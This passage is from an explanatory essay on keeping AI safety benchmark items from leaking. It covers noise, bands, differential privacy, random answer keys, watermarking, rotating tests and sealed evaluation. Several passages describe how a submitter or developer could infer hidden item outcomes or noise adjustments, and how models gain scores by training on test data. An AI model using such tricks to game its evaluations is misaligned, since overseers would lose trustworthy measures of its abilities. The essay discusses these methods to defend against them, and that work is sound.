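Evaluators can avoid most of these conflicts by fixing nested subsets in advance, for example a quick test of 12 tasks inside a standard test of 24 inside the full 48. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) reports overlapping scores that are safe for a similar reason. Its test of Thai law has 1,670 questions based on court decisions. It gives 13 models' scores on all the questions, on a hidden set of 500 and on a public set of 498, all from the same runs. Subtracting both sets from the full test leaves 672 questions, far too many to expose any single result. A breakdown by area of law would need more care. Traffic and transport has only 63 questions, so after about 30 go into each set, a handful may remain.

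### Bands and grades

An evaluator can also publish a range instead of a count, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's grades. On the 48-task suite, the ranges might be 0–11, 12–23, 24–35 and 36–48 passes. If the evaluator drops a task that the model had passed, the model's published range changes only if its count was exactly 12, 24 or 36.

When scores are published in bands, a model can improve from 24 passes to 35 without changing bands, while one more pass would move it up. If a score is near the edge of a band, a single correction can still reveal an item's outcome.

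Census data suggest that coarse reporting protects small counts but makes tables much less accurate. In May 2024 the Office for National Statistics compared its cell key method with a rule that hides counts below 10 and rounds the rest to the nearest 5. On a table with five variables, the rule changed more than 80% of the counts and introduced about ten times as much total error as the cell key method. In a category of 12 tasks, the rule would either publish a count as 10 or hide it.

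### A cell key for test items

An evaluator could use the cell key method, in which the records behind a count determine its noise, though no published evaluation appears to do so. The evaluator would give each of the 48 tasks a secret number, add up the numbers of the tasks a model passed, and use the sum to look up a small adjustment. If a model passed 31 tasks and the adjustment was +1, the evaluator would report 32 every time it published that total.

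This stops a reader from averaging repeated copies, but it can still reveal a task's result if the evaluator issues a correction that drops the task. If the model failed the dropped task, the 31 passed tasks stay the same, so the published count stays at 32. If the model passed it, the sum and the adjustment both change. In that case, the published count changes 84% of the time if adjustments are equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to +2. Any change in the published count therefore proves that the model passed the dropped task.

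The evaluator can fix this by also assigning each set of tasks its own secret number and adding it to the sum. The corrected total then gets a new adjustment whether or not the model passed the dropped task. In an online census tool, users could remove such adjustments by averaging over many different splits. But readers of evaluation reports can't request new tables, and Asghar and Kaafar's averaging attack needed about 100 queries for each count, so an evaluator that publishes a dozen totals from a run faces much less risk.

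Giving every model the same adjustment on the same tasks would be a mistake, although it would keep comparisons between models exact. A submitter could enter a model that answers nothing, and because its true score is zero, its published score would reveal the adjustment applied to every model.

Noise of this size hardly affects estimates of a model's general ability. If a model passes half of all tasks of this kind, the number it passes out of 48 already has a standard deviation of about 3.5, because it depends on which tasks the evaluator chose. The noise raises that to 3.7. It matters more for a category of 12 tasks, where it raises the standard deviation from 1.7 to 2.2. It also matters more when comparing two models on the same tasks, because much of the variation from the choice of tasks cancels out but the noise doesn't.

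Noise can also mislead people who know about it. The Office for National Statistics asked testers to identify individuals in its protected census tables, and the testers' confidence in their claims averaged 74%. A reader of a noisy safety report might be just as confident that a model had failed a task it had passed.

### Differential privacy on 48 tasks

With a privacy parameter of 1, differential privacy adds Laplace noise to each count in a single table. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 tasks, or 3 percentage points on a 48-task suite. If the evaluator publishes several tables and their privacy parameters simply add up, splitting a total of 1 evenly among them multiplies the noise by the number of tables.

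| Tables from the same run | Noise in each count | On 48 items | On 500 items | On 12,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 items | 3 points | 0.3 points | 0.01 points |
| 5 | 7.1 items | 15 points | 1.4 points | 0.06 points |
| 20 | 28 items | 59 points | 5.7 points | 0.24 points |

Twenty tables about a 48-task suite would be worthless, since a true score of 24 could easily appear as a negative number or as more than 48. The relaxed definition reduces the noise, but not enough to make the tables useful. With a δ of 0.001 and normally distributed noise, the standard deviation for 20 tables is still about 12 tasks, or 24 points.

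Whether 20 scores count as 20 tables depends on what the evaluator wants to protect. An evaluator who wants to hide whether one model passed one item doesn't have to divide the budget among the 20 models on a leaderboard, because each outcome affects only one model's score. But if the evaluator wants to hide whether an item is in the test at all, the budget has to cover all 20 scores, because that item affects every one of them.

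Even the noise added to one table can matter in a safety report. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes at least 24 of the 48 tasks. A model that passed 23 would appear to meet the threshold about 18% of the time. The developer could use the exact count internally, but outsiders couldn't check the decision from the published figure.

A small test suite can support one useful noisy table but not a series of them. A short list of exact totals over large blocks, fixed in advance, gives readers more accurate information, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee that noise provides. On a test with 12,000 items, an evaluator can publish 20 tables with that guarantee and lose only a quarter of a percentage point in accuracy.

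### Changing the test

Rounding scores or adding noise to them does not protect an item whose text or answer has already leaked. Some evaluators instead design the test so that a leak does less damage or is easier to detect.

*CapBencher* (2026) is a method for publishing a benchmark without fully revealing its answers. The organisers prepare several correct answers to each question and put only one, chosen at random, in the published key. For instance, if a question asks for a prime number between 10 and 14, both 11 and 13 are right, but the key might accept only 13. If every question has two equally likely answers, even a perfect model should score about 50%. On 48 questions, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 35 or more, so a score that high strongly suggests the model has seen the key or overfitted to it.

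The alarm can miss weaker models that have memorised part of the key. A model that can answer 70% of the questions should score 35% under this scheme. If it has also memorised the key for a fifth of them, it will score about 48%, still below the ceiling. The random key also makes it harder to compare models that haven't memorised it. It shrinks the gap between models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% to five points, and telling them apart on separate sets of questions would take about eight times as many questions. *CapBencher* reports that models keep their order, but a small suite may have too few questions to show it.

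*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) presents a method that can detect smaller leaks. A language model rewords the questions so that the choice of words carries a hidden statistical pattern, which leaves traces in any model trained on them. In tests on small models trained with known amounts of contamination, the method detected contamination that had raised accuracy on the science test ARC-Easy by only 5%. A result that strong would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

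*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, a system that replaces the whole test every six months. Its questions use passages from recent research papers, and models must put sentences in order, fill gaps or choose the text that comes next. The researchers use each test once, then publish it and mark it as expired. Subtracting one test's scores from another's doesn't reveal how a model did on any item, because the tests have no items in common.

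The automatically generated questions are fairly consistent. When Liang and colleagues built the test 32 times from the same papers, one model's scores had a standard deviation of less than a point. For the three question types, the correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, ranged from 0.61 to 0.76. But scores from different editions aren't directly comparable unless the evaluator retests the old models. A test of reordering sentences from a paper also can't replace expert-written tasks that measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

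Liang and colleagues also treat a higher score on public tests than on private ones as a sign of cheating, but the public tests may simply be easier. *NitiBench+* largely avoids this problem by drawing its public and hidden sets in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 13 models' scores on the two sets differed by 0.05 points on average and never by more than 0.16. A new model that scores much higher on the public set than on the hidden one has probably trained on the public set.

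If the hidden set leaks, Akarajaradwong and colleagues plan to replace it with questions from the 672 they keep in reserve. The reserve can't match the original balance of 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law. The smallest area has only 56 questions in total, which leaves at most 27 for the public set and the reserve together. The leaderboard includes 13 models that run only on their providers' servers, so those companies have already received the hidden questions.

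### Sealed evaluation

An evaluator can keep test prompts away from those companies without requiring them to hand over their models. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) built a platform that does this in two ways. In the first, the model and the test items enter a sealed part of a computer that neither owner can look inside. In the second, the two owners' computers exchange encrypted messages to compute the results jointly, without either side seeing the other's data.

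The sealed computer was almost as fast as an ordinary one, taking 0.0535 seconds per item instead of 0.0530 to run the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Encrypted computation took 12.3 seconds per item. For a test of 5,153 items, that is nearly 18 hours instead of about five minutes, and the computers would have to exchange 199 terabytes of data. Encrypted computation also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, though not its weights. Current frontier models are far larger than the one in this experiment.

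Both methods protect the prompts but not the published totals. Rajore and colleagues promise that nobody learns anything except the results, which their platform then posts on a public leaderboard. Readers can still subtract one total from another, so an evaluator still needs a release check and a limit on how often submitters see their scores.

### Why researchers want the item results

Every method that hides outcomes also makes a test harder to scrutinise. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that identified people's sex from photographs with 90% accuracy. A breakdown showed that it was wrong for 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another study, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer, but missed some cancers that all six had found.

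An evaluator could publish the first breakdown as totals for large groups, but the second discovery required comparing results case by case. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend publishing every result for every item, along with the item's labels and other information. They cite an earlier finding that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. They accept exceptions for privacy and practical constraints, but think most evaluators could do this.

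Item results can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examines 1,000 simple deduction questions from the bAbI benchmark, such as which animal a named wolf is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups based on their pattern of passes and failures. The correct answer was "sheep" in one group, mostly "wolf" in another, and mostly "mouse" or "cat" in the third. Some models apparently scored well partly because they favoured certain animals.

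Large collections of such results are already public. The *Measurement Data Bank*, from Stanford's AIMS lab, holds 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items from 270 benchmarks. It includes task-by-task results for five agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Some entries give scores but leave out the systems' answers. AIMS's *Surrogate Public Data*, for example, does this for 21 systems on three tasks.

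Item results can reduce the exposure of held-out items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes adaptive testing, which uses a model's answers so far to choose the next question. In one study of safety benchmarks, this recovered full rankings of models at more than 80% lower cost. If the savings come from asking fewer questions, fewer prompts reach each developer's servers. An evaluator can run adaptive tests using its own item results without publishing them.

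### Private content, public design

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answer keys and scoring rules, but publish its design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its owner keeps the questions secret before use but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

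Mistakes in private items are harder for outsiders to find, so someone has to inspect the items. Rajore and colleagues suggest showing an auditor a random sample. If 100 randomly chosen items are all sound, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the test is sound, because a worse test would pass this check less than 1% of the time. This works for a large benchmark, but a 48-task suite doesn't have 100 items to show. If three of its tasks are faulty and the auditor reads a random half of the suite, the auditor still has a 12% chance of seeing none of the three.

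Truong and colleagues don't say whether evaluators should publish or withhold item outcomes. They warn that several developers could pool their scores to infer the characteristics of a fixed private test, and recommend replacing or rotating the items. Outcomes are useful evidence for the design because they can show whether strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, which often means that the item's answer key is wrong. An outsider can spot this pattern in a table with no item text and ask the evaluator to check. Explaining the pattern usually takes more than outcomes. In the bAbI example, outcomes alone were enough to find the three groups, but the researchers needed the answers to understand them.

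An evaluator could publish a table of outcomes with the items in random order and no text. Ordinary readers would learn nothing about the answer key. But if a developer had kept the prompts and its model's answers, and could match those answers to the outcomes in the table, every pass would confirm a correct answer. Random order makes the matching harder, but including many versions of the same model makes it easier. Two versions that gave the same answer to an item should have the same outcome, which rules out some possible matches.

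Publishing outcomes is safest after the evaluator retires the items. While a test is still in use, the evaluator could give the table only to vetted researchers who agree not to share it with developers. Tests of dangerous abilities may need that restriction even after the items are retired, because the outcomes themselves can be sensitive.
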